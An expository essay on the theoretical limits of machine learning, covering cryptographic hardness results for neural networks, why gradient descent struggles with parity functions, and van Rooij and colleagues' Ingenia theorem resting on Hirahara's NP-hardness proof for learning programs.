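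Daniely and Vardi turn yes/no examples into Gaussian ones by replacing each 1 with a random positive number and each 0 with a random negative number, with sizes that follow the bell curve. A network can recover the original bits by checking signs, except very near zero, because its output cannot jump from 0 to 1. Daniely and Vardi therefore subtract a penalty from the label whenever a number is too close to zero to read reliably, and replace any negative result with zero. Calculating the new label from the old one doesn't require knowing the target function, so a learner for Gaussian inputs would also learn the original yes/no function. This conversion adds two hidden layers to the network. Chen and colleagues found a conversion that adds only one, but it doesn't work with the functions that Daniely and Vardi used.

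Chen and colleagues used learning with rounding, a problem that underlies several proposals for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The function to be learned multiplies each number in the input by a secret number, adds the products, takes the remainder after division by a fixed number and rounds it. A fast learner for two-layer networks would solve this problem in only slightly more than polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also proved that, if either of two other standard cryptographic assumptions holds, networks of some larger constant depth are hard to learn even when the learner can get the output for any input it chooses.

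Li and colleagues start from GapSVP, a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of d given vectors. The problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter than a given length t or at least α times that length. The best known polynomial-time method, from 1982, works only when α is exponential in d. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, works when α is a fixed power of d.

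An earlier reduction connects GapSVP to a problem about a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. Each example is a Gaussian point, labelled with its position along that direction after wrapping the line around a circle many times and adding a little noise. In 100 dimensions, the proof requires at least 20 turns per standard deviation. No efficient test can then distinguish the labels from uniformly random ones. Li and colleagues replace the circle with a continuous periodic function made of straight segments, and show that a one-layer ReLU network can match it exactly over any chosen range. The number of hidden units need only grow slightly faster than √(d log d). A learner that improves on always guessing the average label by even 1/dᶜ, for some fixed c, would yield a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP.

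The hard networks are unusual in that all their hidden units respond to the same secret direction. Known algorithms can learn one-layer networks from Gaussian inputs under some conditions on the weights, such as when the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Li and colleagues leave open whether some very fragile algorithm could learn the hard networks when the noise is exponentially small.

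Natural data may have more structure than Gaussian noise. Photographs, for example, may lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that low-dimensional structure alone does not guarantee easy learning. The proof constructs a surface whose points behave almost like random bits, then reuses target functions based on a pseudorandom generator. The theorem leaves open whether learning is similarly hard on the surfaces that real images lie on.

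### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

All these results assume more than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case. A cipher requires problems that are hard on average and whose solutions the user knows from the start.

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named the possible situations. In "Heuristica", P ≠ NP, but fast algorithms solve every NP problem on almost all inputs from any efficiently generated distribution. In "Pessiland", some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but no one-way functions exist. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still considered it unknown which of these situations is the real one.

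Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2021 that if NP problems are easy on average, an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn all polynomial-size circuits, as long as the examples come from a distribution that an efficient program can sample. Proving this learning problem NP-hard would therefore rule out Heuristica, the hypothetical world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Ruling out Heuristica is itself a major open problem.

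For PAC learning over arbitrary distributions, the obstacle is a 2008 theorem of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao about learners with a free choice of output. The "usual kinds of reduction" it covers are non-adaptive ones, which choose all their queries to the learner before seeing any answers. As stated in Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), the theorem says that no such reduction can establish that PAC learning is NP-hard unless NP is contained in the class coAM. That containment would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. It would mean, for example, that a powerful but untrusted prover could convince a randomised checker, in a short exchange, that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. The theorem leaves room for an NP-hardness proof by other means.

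Hirahara and Nanashima also list three restrictions under which theorists have proved NP-hardness: a fixed class of hypotheses, a limit on the length of the hypothesis, and a limit on the number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues' formal problem has a restriction like the second of these, a bound on the size of the program, so its NP-hardness is not surprising in itself but could depend on that bound.

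GapSVP comes closest to a worst-case foundation, because a learner for Li and colleagues' networks would solve even its hardest instances. But Li and colleagues note that the known NP-hardness proofs for GapSVP cover only values of α that grow more slowly than any power of d. Their theorem needs hardness for every power of d, which P ≠ NP is not known to imply.

### If one-way functions do not exist

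Suppose that every candidate one-way function can be inverted, so all this cryptography fails. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that a single general method could then predict almost any efficiently generated sequence. They called this universal extrapolation but did not publish the details. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied a definition and proofs in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

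One version of the method inverts the function that treats a random string as a program, runs it for t steps and outputs the first part of what it prints. Given the data seen so far, the inverting algorithm finds a random program that would have printed them. Running that program a little further gives a prediction. The algorithm must choose nearly at random among the suitable programs, because an arbitrary one might be misleading. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already shown that if every function can be inverted at all, every function can be inverted in this stronger sense.

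To see why a random program should predict the real source well, suppose that a program of d bits generates the data. A random string begins with that program with probability about 2⁻ᵈ, so the mixture of all programs gives any data sequence at least roughly 2⁻ᵈ times its true probability. The total prediction error, in bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, is therefore at most proportional to d, however long the sequence, and the average error over m symbols is at most proportional to d/m. For a 1,000-bit program and a sequence of a million symbols, that is about a thousandth of a bit per symbol, up to a constant factor.

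Researchers had proved parts of this earlier. In 1993 Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed that if one-way functions don't exist, PAC learning is efficient on average, provided that the target and the examples come from independent sources. In 2006 Naor and Rothblum proved a similar result for sources whose hidden state changes over time, but their learner needed to know the program that generated the data. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner doesn't need to know the program.

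Their main theorem shows that several statements about learning are each equivalent to the hypothesis that no function is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths. This hypothesis is slightly stronger than saying that no ordinary one-way function exists. One of the equivalent statements concerns agnostic learning, in which no rule need fit the data perfectly. An unknown efficient program draws the examples independently, using a secret string of s bits chosen by another unknown efficient program. On average over the secret, an efficient learner comes within ε of the accuracy of the best possible rule, using a number of examples proportional to s/ε². With a 1,000-bit secret and ε = 0.05, s/ε² is 400,000. Another equivalent statement is that an efficient learner can predict the outputs of typical polynomial-size circuits slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs, if it can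 also request the outputs on inputs it chooses. Because the statements are equivalent, even this weak ability implies the stronger ones.

The result holds only on average. For an unusual secret, the running time grows exponentially with the secret's computational depth, which is roughly the difference in length between its shortest description that can be unpacked quickly and its shortest description of any kind. An efficient program produces deep strings only with tiny probability, so hard cases would be difficult to find on purpose. Fortnow objects that the result covers only sources with a fairly small hidden state, because the number of examples needed grows with the length of the secret. He argues that a theory of machine learning should handle very complex sources too.

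Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved a guarantee that covers every efficient source, not just typical ones, but relies on a stronger hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within t steps. The hypothesis is that a fast randomised algorithm can compute, for every string, a value between its ordinary and time-bounded complexity, up to an error logarithmic in the string's length. Under this hypothesis, one algorithm can predict the output of any s-bit program that runs for t steps, even if each symbol depends on all earlier ones. It is accurate at all but a small fraction of positions and runs in time polynomial in t. The hypothesis holds if NP problems are easy on average, so such prediction would be possible in Heuristica.

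Oliveira and Santhanam proved a similar either/or result for many classes of circuits. For each class, either its polynomial-size circuits can compute exponentially secure pseudorandom functions, or some learner can learn those circuits faster than brute force by more than any polynomial factor. Both the learner and the pseudorandom function may use a different circuit for each input length.

### Secret keys and ordinary data

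If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn everything that an efficient program can produce. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that this holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance on typical targets from an arbitrary efficient source. It doesn't follow that any particular source of data is hard to learn. The hard sources above use a secret drawn at random and a function designed to spread the secret's influence so that no efficient test can detect it. Goldberg and colleagues therefore consider the success of machine learning compatible with these theorems. Practical systems exploit regularities in natural data and have no guarantee for arbitrary circuits. Human behaviour could contain cryptographic functions, since people can encrypt messages by hand, but that possibility needs a separate argument.

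Some of these assumptions could fail while others hold. A large quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm could factor quickly and break RSA, so hardness results based on Kearns and Valiant's original assumptions apply only to learners without such a computer. A new attack on lattice problems could undermine the results on one-layer and two-layer networks without affecting those based on local generators. Learning would become easy on average for all efficient sources only if every one-way function failed. In their October 2026 survey of the field, Goldberg and colleagues still treated the existence of one-way functions as an open conjecture and wrote that the learning algorithms in practical use were not known to break standard cryptographic assumptions.

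For an individual source, Hirahara and Nanashima found a criterion for predictability that needs no unproven assumption. They divide a long sequence of bits into blocks and describe each block by a short, fast program with access to all the earlier blocks. An efficient algorithm can predict the next bit to any fixed accuracy at almost all positions if and only if the gap between the average total length of these programs and the theoretical minimum (the entropy) can be made an arbitrarily small fraction of the sequence's length. They also specify one family of algorithms that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does.

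This test is hard to apply to human text or behaviour. Delétang and colleagues, whose experiments Goldberg and colleagues review, used large language models to compress text, images and audio losslessly, so these data clearly contain regularities that an efficient learner can find. But nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so a good compression rate cannot show how much predictable structure remains undiscovered.

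## What gradient descent cannot learn from examples alone

Cryptographic hardness results apply to every efficient learner, but they depend on unproven conjectures. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, and theorists can prove limits on some forms of it without relying on such conjectures. The standard example is a problem that other algorithms solve easily.

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Averaging over all the data at every step would be slow, so engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

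### The parity problem

Suppose the bank records n yes/no facts about each borrower as 1s and 0s, and a borrower repays exactly when an odd number of the facts in some secret subset are 1. The label is the parity of the facts in that subset. If the subset contains facts 1 and 3, a borrower with the record 110 repays and one with 111 defaults. The learner sees uniformly random records with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets.

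An algorithm can solve this by treating each example as an equation. Let s₁ be 1 if fact 1 is in the subset and 0 if not, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. If 110 repaid, s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 repaid, s₂ + s₃ is odd. If 111 defaulted, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and last equations give s₃ = 1, so the second gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, does the same for any n in about n³ steps. For 100 facts, that is about a million steps, and 110 random examples are enough to determine the subset with probability above 99.9%.

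A neural network can also represent any parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a single hidden layer is enough if it has one more ReLU than there are facts in the subset. But training doesn't find the right weights once n is moderately large. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10n hidden ReLUs on random parities. At around n = 30, the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

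### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one fact belongs to one subset but not the other, and flipping it changes one parity and leaves the other alone. Every input on which the two agree is therefore paired with one on which they disagree. A learner that has found 49 of the 50 relevant facts still predicts with 50% accuracy, so its score doesn't show that it is close.

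The same property makes the gradient almost useless. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let p(x) be the network's output on input x and h(x) the correct label. If the loss is the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))², its slope for a given weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first average is the same for every target. Only the second, the correlation between the target parity and g, contains any information about the secret subset.

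Because the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g², so the average squared correlation is the average of g² divided by 2ⁿ. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved. If the target is a random parity, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² bounds the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. The theorem holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights.

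For n = 100, the gradient for one parity typically differs from the average over all parities by at most about 2⁻⁵⁰ G, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ G. Single-precision arithmetic, common in training, has a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the shared part of the gradient is of size G, rounding erases the difference, which is about 67 million times smaller than the rounding error. Double precision could barely represent the difference, but only if someone computed the exact average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

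At n = 30, the learner needs to detect a difference of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of G. An average over a random batch of 1,000 examples has a sampling error of about 3% of G, a thousand times that difference. Sampling is a larger problem than rounding, which does not explain the failure here.

### Learning from averages

The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, turns this argument into a general limit. The learner receives only averages over the data, never individual examples. It specifies a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives that function's average to within a tolerance τ. For instance, the bank's algorithm could obtain the fraction of borrowers who have a job and repaid. Gradient descent on the average loss fits this model, because each slope is an average over the data.

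By the Pythagorean argument, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with any one query. The learner may get the same answer for all the others, so each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance τ of one in ten million, that is at most 10¹⁴ parities per query. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs about 10¹⁶ queries. For n = 200, it needs about 10⁴⁶.

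This bound covers every method that uses only approximate averages, however large the network and however well the queries are chosen, and it would hold even if P = NP. It doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which reads individual examples. It also allows for worst-case errors within the tolerance, whereas the errors in real SGD come from random sampling. The bound shows that each algorithm fails on some parities, but no single parity is hard for every algorithm, because an engineer who knows the subset in advance can start from a network that computes its parity.

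### Networks that escape the limit

SGD can avoid the bound because each small batch contains information that is lost in an average over all the data. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They construct a special network whose weights serve as memory. Each update stores information from the current example, and the rest of the network carries out the steps of the algorithm. On parities, the network can in effect perform Gaussian elimination. The construction takes polynomial time, does not depend on the target, and tolerates a little noise in the updates. Since the network only imitates efficient algorithms, it cannot learn pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn.

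Abbe and Sandon also prove that the construction fails for full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs, if each update contains even a tiny amount of random noise. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows more exactly how SGD's power depends on numerical precision and batch size. Suppose the computer rounds each slope, which lies between −1 and 1, to a precision ρ, and uses batches of b examples. If ρ is below 1/(8b), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learner. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

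With batches of 1,000, the first condition requires a precision of 1/8,000, or about 13 bits, which single precision easily provides. At 13 bits, the second condition would require batches of hundreds of millions of examples. Ordinary training is therefore precise enough to escape the statistical query bound, but it lacks the specially built network. *The subset parity learning problem*, a widely discussed online explanation of the bound, overstates it by claiming that SGD fails on parities for every architecture and batch size.

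### Limits for standard networks

Abbe and Sandon's network is so unlike the ones engineers use that we can infer little from it about ordinary training. Theorems about standard networks need more specific assumptions. Shoshani and Shamir considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random Gaussian starting weights, trained with the full gradient plus a small random disturbance at each step. They proved that this procedure fails on any fixed parity of enough bits, including the parity of all n bits, unless the number of steps or some other quantity, such as the network's width, is exponential in the number of bits in the parity.

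The proof shows that for nearly all random weights the useful part of the gradient is exponentially small, so the weights change almost at random. But its constants are loose. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and a variance of 1 for the starting weights and disturbances, the theorem applies only to parities of about 2,160 bits or more, while training fails in experiments at around 30 bits.

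In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) analysed SGD without added noise. They call the formal link between statistical queries and SGD "tenuous" and give several examples in which the query bounds are too pessimistic. But they also prove that, as the bounds predict, standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn periodic functions, the continuous counterpart of parities, with a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs, d.

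In this analysis, SGD has to turn the first layer's weights towards the few input directions that matter. When the signal in the gradient is much weaker than the sampling noise, the weights move almost like a random walk in d dimensions, which is unlikely to line up with any given direction. The result holds only if rare, extreme examples do not dominate the updates.

Training can fail here even without bad local minima, the more familiar explanation, where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tree tensor networks, a different kind of trainable model, on the parity of all n bits. It proves that no bad local minima of a certain kind block the way to a solution, but that the downhill path can be extremely flat.

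### Parities of a few bits

Networks do learn parities when only a few bits matter. In a k-sparse parity, the secret subset contains k of the n bits. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets, compared with about 10¹⁵ if the subset can be any size.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on such parities, with new random examples at each step. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered, and each batch had between one and 1,024 examples. The 15 main designs included ordinary two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with unusual activation functions. For every combination, at least a fifth of runs reached perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried. Small Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also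 succeeded but needed larger batches. Several designs also learned three-bit parities among 50 bits.

Someone who knew that the rule was a three-bit parity could find it faster by trying every three-bit subset. A wrong subset gives the correct label for a random example with probability one half, so 30 examples almost certainly rule out all 19,599 wrong subsets. This takes fewer than 600,000 checks. A network with ten hidden units performs about 16,000 multiplications per batch of 32 examples in its first layer alone, so it performs more than 600,000 within 40 steps. However, the networks' training did not use the fact that the rule was a parity or the number of bits it involved.

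The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to the best a statistical query algorithm can do. The growth became steeper for larger n. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ steps on new examples, for k of at least 2. For three bits among 50 (k = 3, n = 50), this would be 2,500 steps, up to a constant factor.

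Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for most of the training and then rose abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits had been growing steadily since long before the rise. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that the network was not searching at random. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. Widening the network to as many as three million units did not speed up training as a million parallel searches would. The training time depended mainly on the starting weights.

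This is possible because the starting gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. In a ReLU whose weights all start at 1, the gradient for each bit's weight depends on the average of the parity times that bit, taken over inputs with more +1s than −1s. Multiplying the parity by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, whose average is smaller. Roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough to detect the difference and identify the relevant bits.

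This is compatible with the Pythagorean argument, which limits only the average correlation across all 2ⁿ parities. A standard network can have a fairly large correlation with the relatively few parities of two or three bits and almost none with the rest.

When Barak and colleagues flipped training labels at random, some networks still learned a parity of three bits among 50, even with 49% of the labels wrong. That much noise would defeat ordinary Gaussian elimination, so these networks were not solving a system of linear equations. Theorists believe that to learn a noisy sparse parity of k bits among n, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Gradient descent's disadvantage relative to other algorithms is therefore largest when the labels are perfect.

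### Which functions networks learn easily

More recent experiments show that networks can learn parities from a small share of the possible inputs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned a three-bit parity among 20 bits perfectly from about 300 examples, out of about a million possible inputs. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested a harder case in which the parity depends on half of the bits. With 16 bits, an ordinary three-layer network and a small Transformer both learned such parities reliably from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all inputs. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data equally well, so the networks' inductive bias must favour the parity over memorisation.

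With ten times as many examples, the ordinary network could learn parities of 22 bits, but the Transformer did worse. Given 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity and 10,000 training steps, the Transformer matched only 50.6% of its own training labels. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly. When every batch contained new examples, it failed to learn parities longer than 10 bits within 10,000 steps. Paren concludes that more varied data slow the Transformer's training on parities but do not lower the accuracy it can eventually reach. These failures therefore depend partly on how long the network is trained and do not establish a fixed limit on what it can learn.

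Parity is unusually sensitive to its input. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that, flipped alone, would change the output. The parity of m bits has sensitivity m at every input. Majority, which is 1 when more than half the bits are 1, usually has sensitivity zero, because a single flip can change the output only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a Transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely fails to compute parity on long enough inputs, because almost all such Transformers have zero sensitivity at some inputs. Transformers reliably learn majority at moderate input lengths.

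But the proof also applies to the function that returns the first bit, which trained Transformers also learn reliably at moderate lengths. So a function can be very rare among random networks and still be easy to learn through training. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that Transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions makes them worse at learning some functions when noise corrupts the input bits.

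A better guide is whether a function can be learned in stages. Paren reviews work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues on the "staircase property", which comes close to describing which functions of a few bits SGD can learn efficiently with two-layer networks. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has this property when each bit is +1 or −1. The network can first detect x₁, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. The parity x₁x₂x₃ cannot be learned in stages like this, because knowing only one or two of its bits does not improve predictions.

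### Parities and ordinary data

In the hard cases, the bits are independent and uniformly random, many of them matter, and the learner sees only the final label. Changing any of these conditions can make the problem much easier. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, a three-bit parity matches each of its own bits on 62.5% of inputs and every other bit on about 53%, so counting matches reveals which bits matter. With 20 relevant bits, though, the same bias leaves a correlation of only about two in a million between the parity and each relevant bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that training on intermediate steps also helps.

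The limits on gradient descent also do not restrict what a trained system can later compute. *The subset parity learning problem* points out that a language model might solve a parity puzzle in its input by using mathematics it learned from text. The model could find the secret subset by applying Gaussian elimination to the examples, so gradient descent would not have to find it.

Van Rooij and colleagues' claim covers all present and future learning methods, so parity cannot support it, because standard gradient training fails on parity but other machine learning methods can learn it. Parity is still relevant to today's systems. If some part of human behaviour depended on many features at once, and no smaller set of them predicted it better than chance, standard training on examples of that behaviour alone would probably fail to learn it. Barak and colleagues left open to what extent tasks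 such as language processing and program synthesis contain parity-like subproblems.

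## The Ingenia theorem, a proof offered against general intelligence by learning

An argument against all present and future learning methods must rest on a problem that, unlike parity, none of them can solve efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues describe such a problem in a thought experiment. A fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour, under much better conditions than any real engineer has. Their main result, the Ingenia theorem, is that no efficient method solves this problem.

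Van Rooij and colleagues dispute the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI, and soon. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation (computationalism). If it is, at least one algorithm behaves as people do, namely the one that generates human behaviour, and many others may come close. But they deny that an engineer could find any of these algorithms in a realistic amount of time.

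### Dr. Ingenia's advantages

Real AI systems learn mostly from material scraped from the internet, which has lost much of its context. Engineers seldom know who produced an item, what situation the person was in, or where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues remove these difficulties and add further advantages:

- Ingenia can draw random, unbiased samples of what people do in different situations.
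- The samples contain no errors and nothing irrelevant.
- Ingenia can use any method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The method only has to work occasionally, and the resulting program only has to match human behaviour slightly better than chance.
- A program that meets this standard is certain to exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues therefore treat the time Ingenia needs as a lower bound on the time real engineers need. Guerzhoy objects to this because Ingenia's method must work for any source of samples.

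### The formal problem

Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a size limit K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (s, b), a situation and something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program of at most K bits. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm A that this program describes must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

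where the situation s comes at random from D. On the left is the probability that A responds to a situation in a way that a person might. On the right is the probability that a random response would do so, plus a small margin.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of bits that describe a situation | 100 |
| s | a situation, written as a string of n bits | |
| B | all possible behaviours, written as strings of m bits | m = 10, so 1,024 behaviours |
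| Bₛ | the behaviours that a person might show in situation s | 256 of the 1,024 |
| \|Bₛ\|/\|B\| | chance level | 25% |
| ε(n) | required margin above chance | 1/n, or 1% |
| δ(n) | required probability that the method succeeds | 1/n², or 1 in 10,000 |
| K | greatest permitted length of the program | one million bits |

In the example, Ingenia's method can fail 9,999 times out of 10,000, and when it succeeds, the program it produces has to respond like a person in only 26% of situations. The symbols ε and δ mean something different here than in PAC learning.

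Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, meaning each is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. At n = 100, 1/n² is one in 10,000, while the negligible function 1/2ⁿ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem covers every non-negligible choice of ε(n) and δ(n), so lowering the threshold from 26% to 25.01% would not help Ingenia.

Ingenia writes the program in a language that can be limited to one kind of algorithm, such as neural networks. Van Rooij and colleagues require only that the language can express feedforward networks, logical circuits or finite automata. They think human cognition needs a language that can express any computation, since a person with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, but their proof doesn't depend on having such a language. They also assume that every program in the language runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty can't come from human thought being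 slow to simulate.

The limit K stands for the memory Ingenia has for storing the program. Ingenia can buy more memory and work with a larger limit K′. According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who expects machine learning to reach AGI implicitly assumes that the method keeps working as K′ grows.

### Telling a perfect program from none

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as "somewhat unnatural" and as having no special connection to human cognition. Each example from the source is now a string x of n bits with a one-bit label y. The solver also receives a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

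- In the perfect case, some efficient program M of at most k bits always gives the right label, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- In the chance case, every program M of at most k bits has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n). With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the margin above one half is about 10⁻¹⁹. The solver has to determine which case holds.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. Ker-I Ko had asked in 1991 whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Most proofs in complexity theory would still work if every program could consult the same imaginary helper, whatever questions that helper could answer. Ko showed that no proof of this kind could settle his question, so Hirahara had to use a different kind.

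### Hirahara's proof

The proof starts from a puzzle about logical formulas made of AND and OR, without negation. The task is to make the formula true by setting as few variables as possible to true. In an example from a talk by Hirahara, the formula is

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃).

Setting x₁ to true is enough to satisfy the formula. Without x₁, both x₂ and x₃ must be true. For large formulas, finding the smallest number of variables that must be true is NP-hard, and so is estimating that number to within a factor that grows slowly with the number of variables.

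Hirahara turns the formula into a way of sharing a secret. Each variable stands for a participant, and the secret is a random bit b. A group can work out the secret if setting its variables to true makes the formula true, and otherwise it learns nothing about the secret. For the formula above, let r₁ be a random bit and let r₂ = b ⊕ r₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Participant 2 receives r₁, participant 3 receives r₂, and participant 1 receives both. Participant 1 alone can compute r₁ ⊕ r₂ = b, and so can participants 2 and 3 together. Participant 2 alone learns nothing about b, because r₁ was chosen independently of it.

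The sampler next locks each share with a key. Every participant has a key, a random string of λ bits that stays the same for all examples. To lock one bit of a share, the sampler draws a fresh random string z of the same length, counts the positions where the key and z both have a 1, and flips the share bit if the count is odd. Suppose the key is 1011, z is 1101 and the share bit is 1. The key and z both have a 1 in the first and last positions, an even count, so the locked bit is still 1. Anyone with the key can repeat the count and recover the share. The locked bit looks random to anyone without the key.

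An example x consists of all the random strings and all the locked shares, and its label is the secret b. Each example uses a new secret, new shares and new random strings, but the same keys.

If θ participants can reconstruct the secret, a program that stores their θ keys can always predict the label. Its length is about θλ bits, because the keys are much longer than the rest of the program. A much shorter program can't store enough keys, since random strings can't be compressed. Hirahara defines a program as knowing a key if someone who has the program needs only a few extra bits to write the key down. A program of length ℓ knows at most about ℓ/λ keys. He proves that the shares under the keys it doesn't know look random to the program. If they didn't, someone could use the program and a few extra bits to reconstruct one of those keys, so the program would already know that key.

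Now suppose that every group able to reconstruct the secret has more than 2θ members. A program of θλ bits can contain at most about θ keys, too few to reveal anything about b. Without that information, it predicts the label essentially no better than a coin toss, however long it runs. The length of the shortest successful program therefore indicates roughly how many variables the formula needs, which is NP-hard to determine.

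The theorem is stronger because of how the solver receives the source. In Hirahara's version, the input includes a complete circuit that turns random bits into examples. The keys are part of this circuit, so the solver can read them all but still has to find the smallest sufficient group. The solver can also run the circuit to draw samples. Van Rooij and colleagues give the solver only samples, so their form of the problem is at least as hard.

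### From a learner to an answer

Van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem by contradiction. They suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and the two labels as the possible behaviours, so that chance level is 50%. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the method on samples from the source to obtain a program.
3. Draw fresh samples and count how often the program gives the right label.
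4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if this score is clearly above 50%, and "chance" if it isn't.

In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so the method sometimes finds a program that does better than chance, and with enough repetitions at least one run very likely succeeds. In the chance case, any program the method outputs has at most k bits, so it does no better than a coin toss, apart from the negligible margin. Fresh samples are needed because a program could have memorised the labels of the old ones.

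Suppose a successful run yields a program with 60% accuracy, and the test accepts any program that scores above 55%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that t samples give a misleading result is at most e^(−2t × 0.05²). For a single program, 922 samples bring this chance below 1%.

If only one run in 10,000 succeeds, Ingenia needs about 46,000 runs for a 99% chance of at least one success. With so many tests, a coin-tossing program might pass by luck. Keeping the total risk of this below 1% requires about 3,070 samples per test, or 141 million in all. If a successful program is right only 51% of the time, the margin to detect is ten times smaller, so each test needs a hundred times as many samples. Apart from a logarithmic factor, these numbers grow only in proportion to 1/δ(n) and 1/ε(n)², so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

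Both this procedure and Hirahara's reduction make random choices. Together they would turn a fast method for AI-by-Learning into a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. The theorem is therefore that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning if BPP does not contain all of NP.

Setting K equal to k also requires that Ingenia's language can express the perfect program in about k bits. A general programming language can, with a fixed overhead. But Hirahara notes that programs can represent a function more compactly than circuits, so the same limit may be more restrictive for an engineer who builds only networks or circuits. He gives a companion theorem for circuits, in which the permitted size is exponential in n.

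### How much depends on the size limit

The reduction works because every program of at most k bits fails in the chance case. If Ingenia's method could output a longer program, that program might pass the test in both cases, so passing would not show which case holds.

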